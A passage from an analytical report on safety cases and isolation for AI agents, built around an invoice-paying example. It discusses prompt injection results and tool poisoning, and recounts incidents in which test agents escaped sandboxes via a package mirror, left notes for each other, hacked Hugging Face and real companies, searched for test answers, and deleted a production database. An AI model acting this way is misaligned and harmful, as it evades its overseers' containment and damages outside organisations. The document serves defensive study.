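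In some of the failures, agents misused access they were supposed to have. In the computing task, any agent could stop or shrink another person's job. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a company that measured only the total could miss the harm to individual users.

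Other agents did too little. As teams in the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients even though the agent responsible had all the relevant facts. Instructions to book such patients the same day and to act on what callers said raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, with no change to the team's connections.

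Cutting connections had mixed effects. In the computing task, Opus 5 teams that could not communicate achieved 7% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams that could. At the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better without direct messages. Segmentation can therefore create a hazard as well as remove one. If the email subagent can send the planner only an invoice number, it cannot pass on a stranger's instructions, but it also cannot warn the planner that the email looks forged. The company could restore some protection by adding a yes-or-no field that sends suspicious invoices to the clerk.

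### Where the analysis stops

Supporters of connection rules can object that hazard analysis has no natural stopping point. The clerk and the wiki page are in scope, so perhaps the person who wrote the page and the manager who trained the clerk should be too. The fraud began in a supplier's mailbox, which depends on the supplier's staff and email provider. Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, observes that in most systems almost every component can indirectly affect every other, and recommends concentrating on direct interactions.

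The company could draw the boundary around the people and procedures it controls and record everything outside as an assumption, for example that its bank sends money to the account number it receives. This is a reasonable choice, but a reviewer could reasonably choose a different boundary.

Hazard analysis also depends on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to guide new practitioners who "may get stuck" and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The method could make an analysis more complete, but the analyst still has to know enough about the system to fill in the scenarios.

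The safety standards' independence rule raises a similar problem. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, part of an online discussion of IEC 61508, Ladkin (2013) noted that engineers must analyse whether one piece of software could interfere with another, then asked how anyone establishes that the analysis was done well.

A connection rule is easier to audit, because two assessors with the same list of connections and tested controls should arrive at nearly the same scope, while two teams of hazard analysts may imagine different accidents. A hazard analyst who had never heard of the marketing agent would probably leave it out. Someone tracing connections back from the payment service would find it through the shared memory, but would not find the wiki.

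However, the audit cannot show that the company chose the right sensitive zone. The ledger is in the zone because somebody did a small hazard analysis and realised that a false account number could misdirect a payment. Without that analysis, an assessor could have traced every connection to the payment service correctly and still missed components that could change the ledger but had no connection to the payment service.

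## Whether a language model can serve as a boundary

How much the invoice agent's safety case must cover depends mostly on whether the planner follows instructions that it finds in data. If the planner reliably refused to, the company could leave out the email subagent, the inbox, the shared memory and the marketing agent, though it would in effect be using a language model as a firewall. If the planner sometimes follows such instructions, the safety case must cover all four.

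### Why permitted connections carry instructions

A stranger's email can cause a wrong payment without breaking any firewall rule, because the company permits every connection involved.

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If a customer types a database command into the name field of a web form, a properly written program stores it as a name. Programmers do get this wrong, but the fix is well known and works for any input. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the owner's instructions, the conversation so far and the text of any email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers mark which part came from whom and train the model to give the owner's part priority. But the model learns this from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

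The planner also cannot ignore everything that sounds like an instruction, because its job is to act on strangers' requests for money, such as invoices. An email saying that a supplier has changed banks may be routine or the start of a fraud, and the wording could be identical in both cases.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

To measure a model's resistance, testers plant instructions in the data it reads during a task and count how often it follows them. The result depends heavily on where those instructions come from. A fixed test set contains attacks collected beforehand, often while testing other models, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and tries something else when an attack fails.

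In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human entrants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

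Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four other defences were detectors that screen text for attacks. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Many of the attacks that got through read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of genuine mail.

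Newer models resist attacks much better than those of 2025, but a low score on a fixed test set still shows only that a defence stops known attacks.

The measured rate also depends on who is attacking. On a selected subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the human entrants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. OpenAI found the reverse when it tested GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such attacks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, and human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI expects automated attackers to improve along with the models they are built from, so a rate measured this year may be too low for next year.

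*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Unlike a stranger emailing an unfamiliar company, they could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets a single turn.

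### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers both kinds of test. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, chose the fixed set of 1,804 attacks from its competitions because they worked on several models. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained on the same scenarios. The browser attacks came from tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

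| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 0.1% | 1.0% (estimate for 15 attempts) | Not reported |
| Computer use, trained attacker | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (200 attempts each) | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, attacks from an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 (10 attempts each) | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, earlier trained attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (200 attempts each) | 18 of 40 |
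| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 (200 attempts each) | 36 of 40 |

The extra safeguards are probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also blocked tool calls that looked dangerous.

The first and last rows would give very different impressions if a company quoted either one alone. Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test because that attacker trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each.

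All the successful attacks in the last row, before the extra safeguards, came through Claude Opus 4.8. This older model answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's classifiers suspects that a request involves hacking, and it answered about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier did not pick those requests at random, so they may have contained attacks that were easier to resist.

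A safety case for an agent that runs on Fable 5.1 therefore also has to cover the older model that handles fallbacks. The classifier reacts to text, so a stranger's email could influence which model handles it. Fallbacks were much rarer outside coding, occurring in under 10% of the fixed tests of computer use and other tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of injected instructions in internal tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model. It also gives an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed on a fixed set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker used in the internal tests, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more than 0.21% of the time.

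### From one attempt to a thousand

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the rate for Fable 5.1 on the fixed set, and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives

$$P = 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A planner that resists 99.9% of attempts would therefore have about a 63% chance of giving way at least once.

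Real attempts are not independent, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 18 of them, but the attacker broke only 7. When successes cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance that a given company will suffer at least one successful attack, but a company with a weak spot can expect several.

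However, attackers also learn, which raises the risk. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. Once an attacker finds wording that works, reusing it has a far better than 0.1% chance of success, and it may work against every other company that uses the same model. Across the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the entrants did not run out of ideas. But that trend combines hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how a single attacker would fare by working persistently on one planner.

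### Text that comes from another agent

Two of the four disputed components are agents themselves, so the planner must also resist text written by another model. OpenAI tested a setup similar to the shared memory. It gave an agent a browsing task without an internet connection and left a simulated message board where the agent would find it. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages in 52% of samples. Astra looked at the board and interacted with it in 27% of samples, but never followed the instructions.

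OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary work. The test also leaves out agents that work for the same user in the same coding software, although OpenAI had noticed such agents communicating during internal testing. Those agents' relationship is closer to the one between the email subagent and the planner.

The subagent could make the invoice agent safer, because a stranger's instruction would reach the planner only if it remained in the subagent's summary. It could also give the instruction more weight, if the planner is more likely to act on a report from its own subagent than on an email. The text can also get through without influencing the subagent's model. In the three-agent system that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked, a program pasted the planted instruction into the next agent's task.

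Evidence about the inbox therefore does not settle the question for the subagent. Entrants in the competition controlled part of one document and had one turn to influence the agent. To exclude the subagent under the card industry's rule, the company would have to assume that an attacker fully controls it. That attacker could choose every message, read the planner's replies and use them to adjust the next message.

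### The case for a boundary outside the model

Brooker argued in *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026) that the boundary has to lie outside the agent. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product of the kind he recommends. He starts from the fact that a model only produces text and needs tools to affect the world. People want agents because they can handle cases that nobody planned for. Restraining the model from the inside works against that flexibility, and it is hard to give strong guarantees about what a model will think. Brooker accepts that careful prompting helps an agent do its job, but considers it insufficient for safety.

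His "box" is a layer of ordinary code around the agent. The agent's environment blocks all network traffic except through a single gateway, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. If the rules allow one refund per order, and never more than the customer paid, the company can work out the most it could lose in refunds without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection.

The guarantee covers only what the rules specify. Brooker's sample rule checks who is asking and whether the refund is below 500, so it does not limit the total refunded. He also points out that the tools must not have unexpected side effects an agent could trigger. A payment service that retried a rejected payment with an old account number would fail that condition.

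Refunds suit the method well because the agent cannot change the purchase price. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent is a supplier record that the planner cannot edit, but a new supplier has no such record yet. A gateway can refer the bank details to a clerk, but it cannot itself judge whether they are genuine.

### The case for counting the model

Controls outside the model fail too, and businesses have suffered breaches because their segmentation was faulty. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (code meant to check an agent's actions). If a safety case can rely on a firewall that somebody might misconfigure, it seems inconsistent to reject a model as a boundary because it might fail.

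Safety cases can also use probabilities, as the sketch by Buhl and colleagues does. The company could set a limit on how often it expects to misdirect a payment, and the planner's resistance could then count towards meeting that limit.

The thousand attempts in the calculation are also more than many attackers would get. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of leading the company to shut the attacker out for good. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

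$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2%. The result depends on keeping the attacker out, which is difficult when a new email address costs nothing.

Strict mediators also prevent agents from completing some legitimate work. CaMeL, for example, completed far fewer banking tasks with its policy checks on. A company may switch off a mediator that blocks too much legitimate work, or let staff bypass it.

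These are good reasons to give the model some weight, but the comparison with firewalls is weakest when an attacker can keep trying. A firewall that blocks a port will normally keep blocking it through repeated attempts, unless somebody changes its settings or finds a flaw in its software. An attacker facing a model can reword the message each time, and nobody can list in advance the wordings that will work.

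Extra layers help less than a company might expect from multiplying their failure rates. Against the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, a reduction of more than three-quarters. For Sonnet 5, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%, whereas the same proportional reduction would have brought it to about 4%. Most of the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 therefore also got past the probes.

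### Applying "reasonable assurance"

The card industry's standard of proof is reasonable assurance, not certainty, for either kind of barrier. An assessor can apply this standard to a gateway by reading its rules, trying to break them and checking that the agent has no other route to its tools. These checks could give reasonable assurance of a narrow claim, such as "the planner cannot pay an account that is missing from the supplier record". They could not support the claim that every payment is correct, because the rules do not cover whether an invoice is genuine.

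It is hard to see how a model could pass a penetration test on the coding results, where attacks got through in 36 of 40 scenarios with the extra safeguards running. The browser results look much better, since none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with the safeguards on. But those attacks came from tests of an older model, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence's record against existing attacks can be a poor guide to how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

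On this evidence, the company should not exclude the inbox, the email subagent, the memory or the marketing agent from the safety case because of the planner's resistance alone. It could keep all four in scope and treat the planner as a partial barrier, using its measured resistance to estimate how often an attack through them would succeed. The safety case might then need less evidence about each component.

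### What to measure

To justify this, a measurement would have to use the company's own system, with its real prompts, its tools and any fallback model, and count payments to the wrong account. The attackers should include people and automated systems, know how the defences work, and have time to adapt to them. For the email subagent and the marketing agent, the attackers should control everything each one sends over many turns.

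The tests should also include honest but confusing text. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But an unauthorised transaction would lose a company the same amount of money whether or not anyone meant to mislead the planner.

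Testers should report the chance that at least one attack succeeds over the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make, with a margin for the size of the test. If they make $N$ independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about $3/N$. For the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, that limit is about 0.1%, the same rate that gave a 63% chance of a breach in a thousand attempts. To show that the chance over a thousand attempts is below 1%, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, more than all the entrants in the competition made against 13 models combined. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

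Limiting the number of attempts would make the task much easier. Suppose ordinary code let the planner see text from at most ten unverified senders a year, one email each, and sent everything else to a clerk. About 3,000 test attempts without a success would then be enough to support a claim that strangers have less than a 1% chance per year of getting through by that route. The safety case would have to cover the code that enforced the limit, and verified suppliers would need a separate limit because their mailboxes could be hacked.

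## Whether an agent's connections can be listed and kept isolated

A gateway or a typed field protects the invoice agent only if no other route leads to the money. The connection, authority and flow rules all depend on tracing routes through a graph, so a missing arrow can leave a dangerous component out of the safety case. On an office network, an assessor can find most of the arrows from firewall rules and access lists. But agents make some of their connections while they work, and the company may learn of them only afterwards.

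### Where the connections come from

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares the security controls of 21 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. As of April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open and which network addresses it may contact. Fifteen ask for approval of individual actions, and 14 accept written policies. None gives users trust labels like those in FIDES. A company that buys an agent can therefore usually start drawing a connection graph from the product's settings, but it will probably have to build flow tracking itself.

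The settings reveal only part of what the agent can reach.

| Connection | Visible before the run? | What the settings may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | Yes | What each server connects to in turn |
| Tools discovered during a run | Only during it | Text in a new tool's description |
| Subagents | The right to create them is; the subagents themselves are not | How much of the parent's access each one inherits |
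| Persistent memory | The store is; its future contents are not | Whether the agent has saved something sensitive there |
| Sandbox | Yes | Services that several sandboxes share |
| Allowed network destinations | Yes | Who else can use each destination |
| Delegated credentials | Those the company issued are | Credentials that the agent finds for itself |

A tool server can pass text to an agent's model even if the model never calls it. Under the Model Context Protocol, each server describes its own tools, and the model reads the descriptions before it calls anything. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* treats these descriptions as part of the attack surface because they can influence which tool the model picks. The protocol has also let servers announce new tools partway through a session, so the description an assessor approved may not be the one the model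 reads later.

Some public servers carry hostile text. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues ran automated scanners over 1,899 open-source servers and flagged 5.5% for "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions. A scanner's flag is weaker evidence than a confirmed attack, but it is a good reason to list public servers as a possible source of hostile text.

The assessor can apply the card industry's rule on potential connections to subagents by counting the planner's permission to create them as a connection. If subagents inherit all of their parent's permissions, one entry in the inventory can represent every subagent the planner might start, with an arrow to everything the planner can reach. This entry assumes the worst case, but the company can complete it before the run.

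Sandboxes restrict what a program can access on the machine where it runs. Wang and colleagues contrast Codex, which runs in a container without network access, with Aider, a coding agent that has no sandbox. An assessor can start from an almost empty graph of connections for Codex, but the graph for Aider has to include whatever the user's account can reach.

Credentials are harder to list, because an agent can acquire one that nobody gave it. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a study by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a common case in web browsers with built-in agents. When the agent opens a website, the browser automatically sends the user's login cookies. Every account the user has left logged in is therefore a connection, even though nobody entered it in the agent's settings.

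Trail of Bits divides these browsers into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It then classifies tools by what they carry between zones. A tool can bring outside text into the conversation, bring in private data from a website, change something on a website, or send data from the conversation to the outside. If an agent's tools can both bring in outside text and send data out, a stranger can steal the conversation. If they can also bring in private data from websites, the stranger can steal from any account where the user is logged in.

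The classification is useful for an inventory because it records what each connection carries and in which direction. A list of tools would show "the planner can use the web" as one entry, but that entry covers at least two data flows, one in each direction, and an attacker needs both to steal anything.

### Boundaries that widen with use

A correct graph can go out of date without anyone deliberately changing the system. Wang and colleagues point out that a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests, and that many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the interruptions. Each click adds a permission. The researchers found no principled way in current products to narrow the boundaries again, so the agent's reach can grow for as long as people use it.

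An agent's connections can lead to serious harm even without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an overly broad sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production systems. An assessor who traced connections back from the production database should have found this connection, because it was in the configuration.

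Several products read a file of written policies in ordinary English, such as a rule never to touch the production database. Wang and colleagues note that the model enforces these rules on itself, so the assessor should leave the arrow in the graph even if the file forbids that connection.

If permissions granted through "always allow" expired at the end of each task, the company would only have to reconsider its graph when somebody asked for a permanent permission. Staff would see more prompts, though, and people stop reading prompts when they see too many.

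### When a note enlarges the sensitive zone

Suppose the planner looks up a supplier's account number in the ledger and, to save time, writes it in the shared memory. It then uses the saved number to pay the next invoice without checking the ledger. Neither the company's network nor any component's list of permissions has changed.

The sensitive zone has grown, however. The ledger belongs to the zone because a false account number in it would misdirect the next payment, and this is now true of the memory as well:

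$$Z = \{\text{payment service}, \text{ledger}\} \quad \text{becomes} \quad Z' = Z \cup \{\text{shared memory}\}.$$

Before the change, the marketing agent's shortest chain to the zone had three steps:

$$\text{marketing agent} \rightarrow \text{shared memory} \rightarrow \text{planner} \rightarrow \text{payment service}.$$

Afterwards it has one, because the marketing agent can write to the memory directly.

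The company can therefore no longer use evidence about the planner to justify leaving the marketing agent out of the safety case. It has to either separate the agent from the memory or include the agent in the case.

A tool that compared today's firewall rules and permissions with yesterday's would find no difference. The set of arrows $E$ would still be correct, but the assessor would be using the wrong $Z$. If the safety case also claimed that bank details stay private, the zone would grow as soon as the planner saved the number, even if it never read the number back. Under the card industry's rule, too, any system that stores card data becomes part of the cardholder data environment.

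The company could scan everything the planner writes to the memory and block anything that looks like an account number. This would catch a number copied exactly but could miss one that the planner had split in two or spelled out in words. It would be more reliable to change the payment service so that it accepts only a supplier's reference number and looks up the account in the ledger. A false account number in the memory could then not redirect a payment on its own, although a note there could still lead the planner to change the ledger.

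### A package mirror that became a shared memory

In 2026, agents at OpenAI turned an ordinary piece of infrastructure into a shared memory, though nobody intended it. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents' only network access was to an internal service for installing software packages.

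That service was Artifactory, which fetches packages from public collections on the internet and keeps copies. Each agent ran in its own container and was supposed to use this mirror only for packages. In its later technical report, OpenAI explains that the containers shared one set of credentials, which also let the agents write files to the mirror.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another container might have the file, and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents found such notes from the next day onward and began leaving their own. No agent had to break anything to do this. The shared credentials had created a chain between every pair of containers:

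$$\text{container}_1 \rightarrow \text{mirror} \rightarrow \text{container}_2.$$

Agents also used the mirror to reach the internet. It needed internet access to fetch packages, and by May 26 agents had found how to make it fetch other things. In this attack, called server-side request forgery, the attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly. The mirror was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own internet access on behalf of agents that were supposed to have none.

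An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, after an alert, responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the mirror as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board was or why it mattered.

In early July the agents' activity crashed the mirror, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credentials from new research work and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again and started a new message board, this time writing their notes in folder names.

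On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the mirror, where a different flaw let it out. An inventory that recorded only direct connections would have understated what the agents could reach.

Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They used credentials that other people had accidentally published, including 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. A list of the credentials OpenAI had issued could not have included these.

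The agents were unusual, so a company can generalise only so far from this case. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and ran without its product safeguards. OpenAI later found in a test that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions from its products. An ordinary planner is much less likely to attack its own package mirror. But the card industry's test for leaving a component out of scope assumes that an attacker controls that component, and such an attacker could use the same flaws.

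Being blocked on a task seems to have made the behaviour more likely. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A company that tests its agent's isolation should therefore include jobs the agent cannot finish by permitted means, such as paying an invoice when the ledger is offline.

### Allowed destinations that outsiders share

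The mirror was meant to be connected to the internet. A similar difficulty arises with any allowed destination that also serves outsiders, even if nobody finds a flaw in it.

A list of allowed destinations names machines or web domains. Suppose it lets an agent $a$ contact only one destination $d$, and an outsider $o$ can also use $d$. Two chains are then possible:

$$a \rightarrow d \rightarrow o \quad \text{and} \quad o \rightarrow d \rightarrow a.$$

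The first route can carry data out, and the second can carry instructions in. The list blocks every other route but not these two, because each step uses a permitted connection.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the outward chain with two sites that many companies would allow. In one attack, an injected instruction told the agent to open a Wikipedia address that began with a stolen word, such as a person's name. The page didn't exist, but the browser still looked up the address in the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker who could observe that unencrypted request could read the word. In another attack, the agent put the stolen data in a Google search alongside very unusual terms. Google shows site owners which searches led to their pages, so an attacker whose page matched the unusual terms could read the rest of the search.

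The OpenAI agents used public services in a similar way. After breaking into Hugging Face's servers, they exchanged commands and results with those servers through a public dataset. A program on each server checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds. This traffic could have looked like ordinary use of a popular site to a firewall that allowed Hugging Face.

eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testing company, Frontier Security, expected its environment to prevent outside access, but the model found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without attacking it. The model downloaded the test's official files and searched them for solutions. The parties disagree about how much to blame the model and how much to blame the set-up.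 ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) attributes the access to an overly permissive list of allowed destinations.

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent's planner download invoices from a file-sharing service. A thief can open an account on the same service and share a folder that anybody can write to. If the planner can upload files as well as download them, it can send suppliers' bank details to the thief without contacting an unapproved domain. The graph therefore needs separate points for the company's folder and everyone else's.

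Trail of Bits proposes that agents adopt a version of the same-origin policy, which web browsers use to keep sites from reading each other's data. The agent would keep a list of every site and file that had contributed to its conversation:

- With nothing on the list, it could send requests anywhere.
- With one origin on the list, it could send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

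This rule would stop an attack that uses text from one site to steal data from another, but it would not stop every attack that Trail of Bits carried out. In one, a malicious direct message on Instagram contained instructions for the agent to collect the user's contacts, which the agent could send back through Instagram's own chat. The rule would allow this attack because it took place entirely within one origin. The rule would also be too strict for the invoice agent, which has to combine a supplier's invoice with the company's ledger before it can pay.

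Limiting what a connection can do is often better than removing connections. For example, staff could fill a package mirror in advance, make it read-only and give it no connection to the internet. An agent could still install packages from the mirror, but could not use it to forward requests or pass notes to another agent. However, nobody could install a package that the staff had not foreseen.

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and now forbids high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It makes an exception for a service that provides cached internet content to specific workflows. An assessor would have to examine that service as closely as the old mirror.

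### Tests that were supposed to be offline

In several other incidents, configuration errors left models with open access to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these errors from OpenAI's case, in which an agent exploited a previously unknown flaw.

| Model | How it got online | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploited flaws in the package mirror | Broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on other services |
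| Four Claude models | Misconfigured test environment | Entered real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| Google's Gemini | The same tester's environment | Entered three companies' systems |
| A Meta model | The same tester's environment | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service |
| Kimi K3 | GitHub was reachable | Downloaded the test's files to look for solutions |

The tester in the Claude, Gemini and Meta cases was Irregular, which builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access, and neither company knew.

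In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company but could reach the real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. The model was in effect applying a connection rule that put anything it could reach in scope for attack.

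In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from that system, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had not known that the company existed. PyPI connected them because the model could upload packages to it and the company automatically ran packages it downloaded from there.

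In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the system was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so a company should not count on a model to stop itself. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

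Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that in Google's May incidents, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and used credentials from a public repository to get into two others. It was already inside by the time it identified the companies as real and stopped. Meta's model also got unintended internet access because of an error by Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet from an Irregular environment that was supposed to be isolated.

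Intended access belongs in a separate category, as a different incident shows. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given them open internet access. The graph was correct, and the failure lay in how the agents used a known connection.

### Why nobody noticed the open connection

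Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations led to an incident, usually after hundreds of steps. Logs were little help in spotting these incidents, because a model that is supposed to hack a simulated company constantly produces suspicious activity. Irregular has an interest in presenting the problem as rare, but Anthropic's first review found a similarly low rate, with six harmful runs among the 141,006 it examined.

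At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have only about a 10% chance of finding an incident:

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.10.$$

The connection itself would have been far easier to find, because it was open whether or not a model used it. A short program that tried to load an outside web page could have revealed it before the test began. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. A company can test for an open path without waiting for a model to misuse it, which is a strong practical argument for reasoning about connections.

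The same check would have been falsely reassuring at OpenAI, because a program that tried to reach the internet directly from a container would have failed, as the agent did on July 9. Finding the indirect route required attacking the mirror.

The connection also stayed open because no single organisation had a complete map of the connections. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular's tests typically had internet access, which it considers necessary for some realistic exercises, while the developers' prompts described a closed environment. A company whose agent uses a vendor's tool server could easily make the same mistake if each side assumed the other had restricted the server.

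Even afterwards, it was hard to list which runs had been connected. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found the fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The final search is reassuring, but Anthropic needed two attempts even with full access to its own records.

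The accounts also differ on the cause. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three different fictional scenarios. An assessor would need to know which account is right before deciding whether the problem is fixed, because correcting one scenario would not close a path that several shared.

### Older evidence from business networks

Businesses had trouble keeping networks separate long before agents. In late 2013, thieves used a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor to enter the network of Target, an American retailer, and took about 40 million card numbers. Target said assessors had certified that September that it met the card industry's standard. In 2014, staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded that the thieves had apparently moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the systems holding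 customers' data, which suggested that Target had not isolated those systems properly.

The contractor had a legitimate reason to connect, because it used Target's systems for billing and project management. Its login, like the package mirror, provided a connection that was permitted for a narrow purpose but led much further than the company intended.

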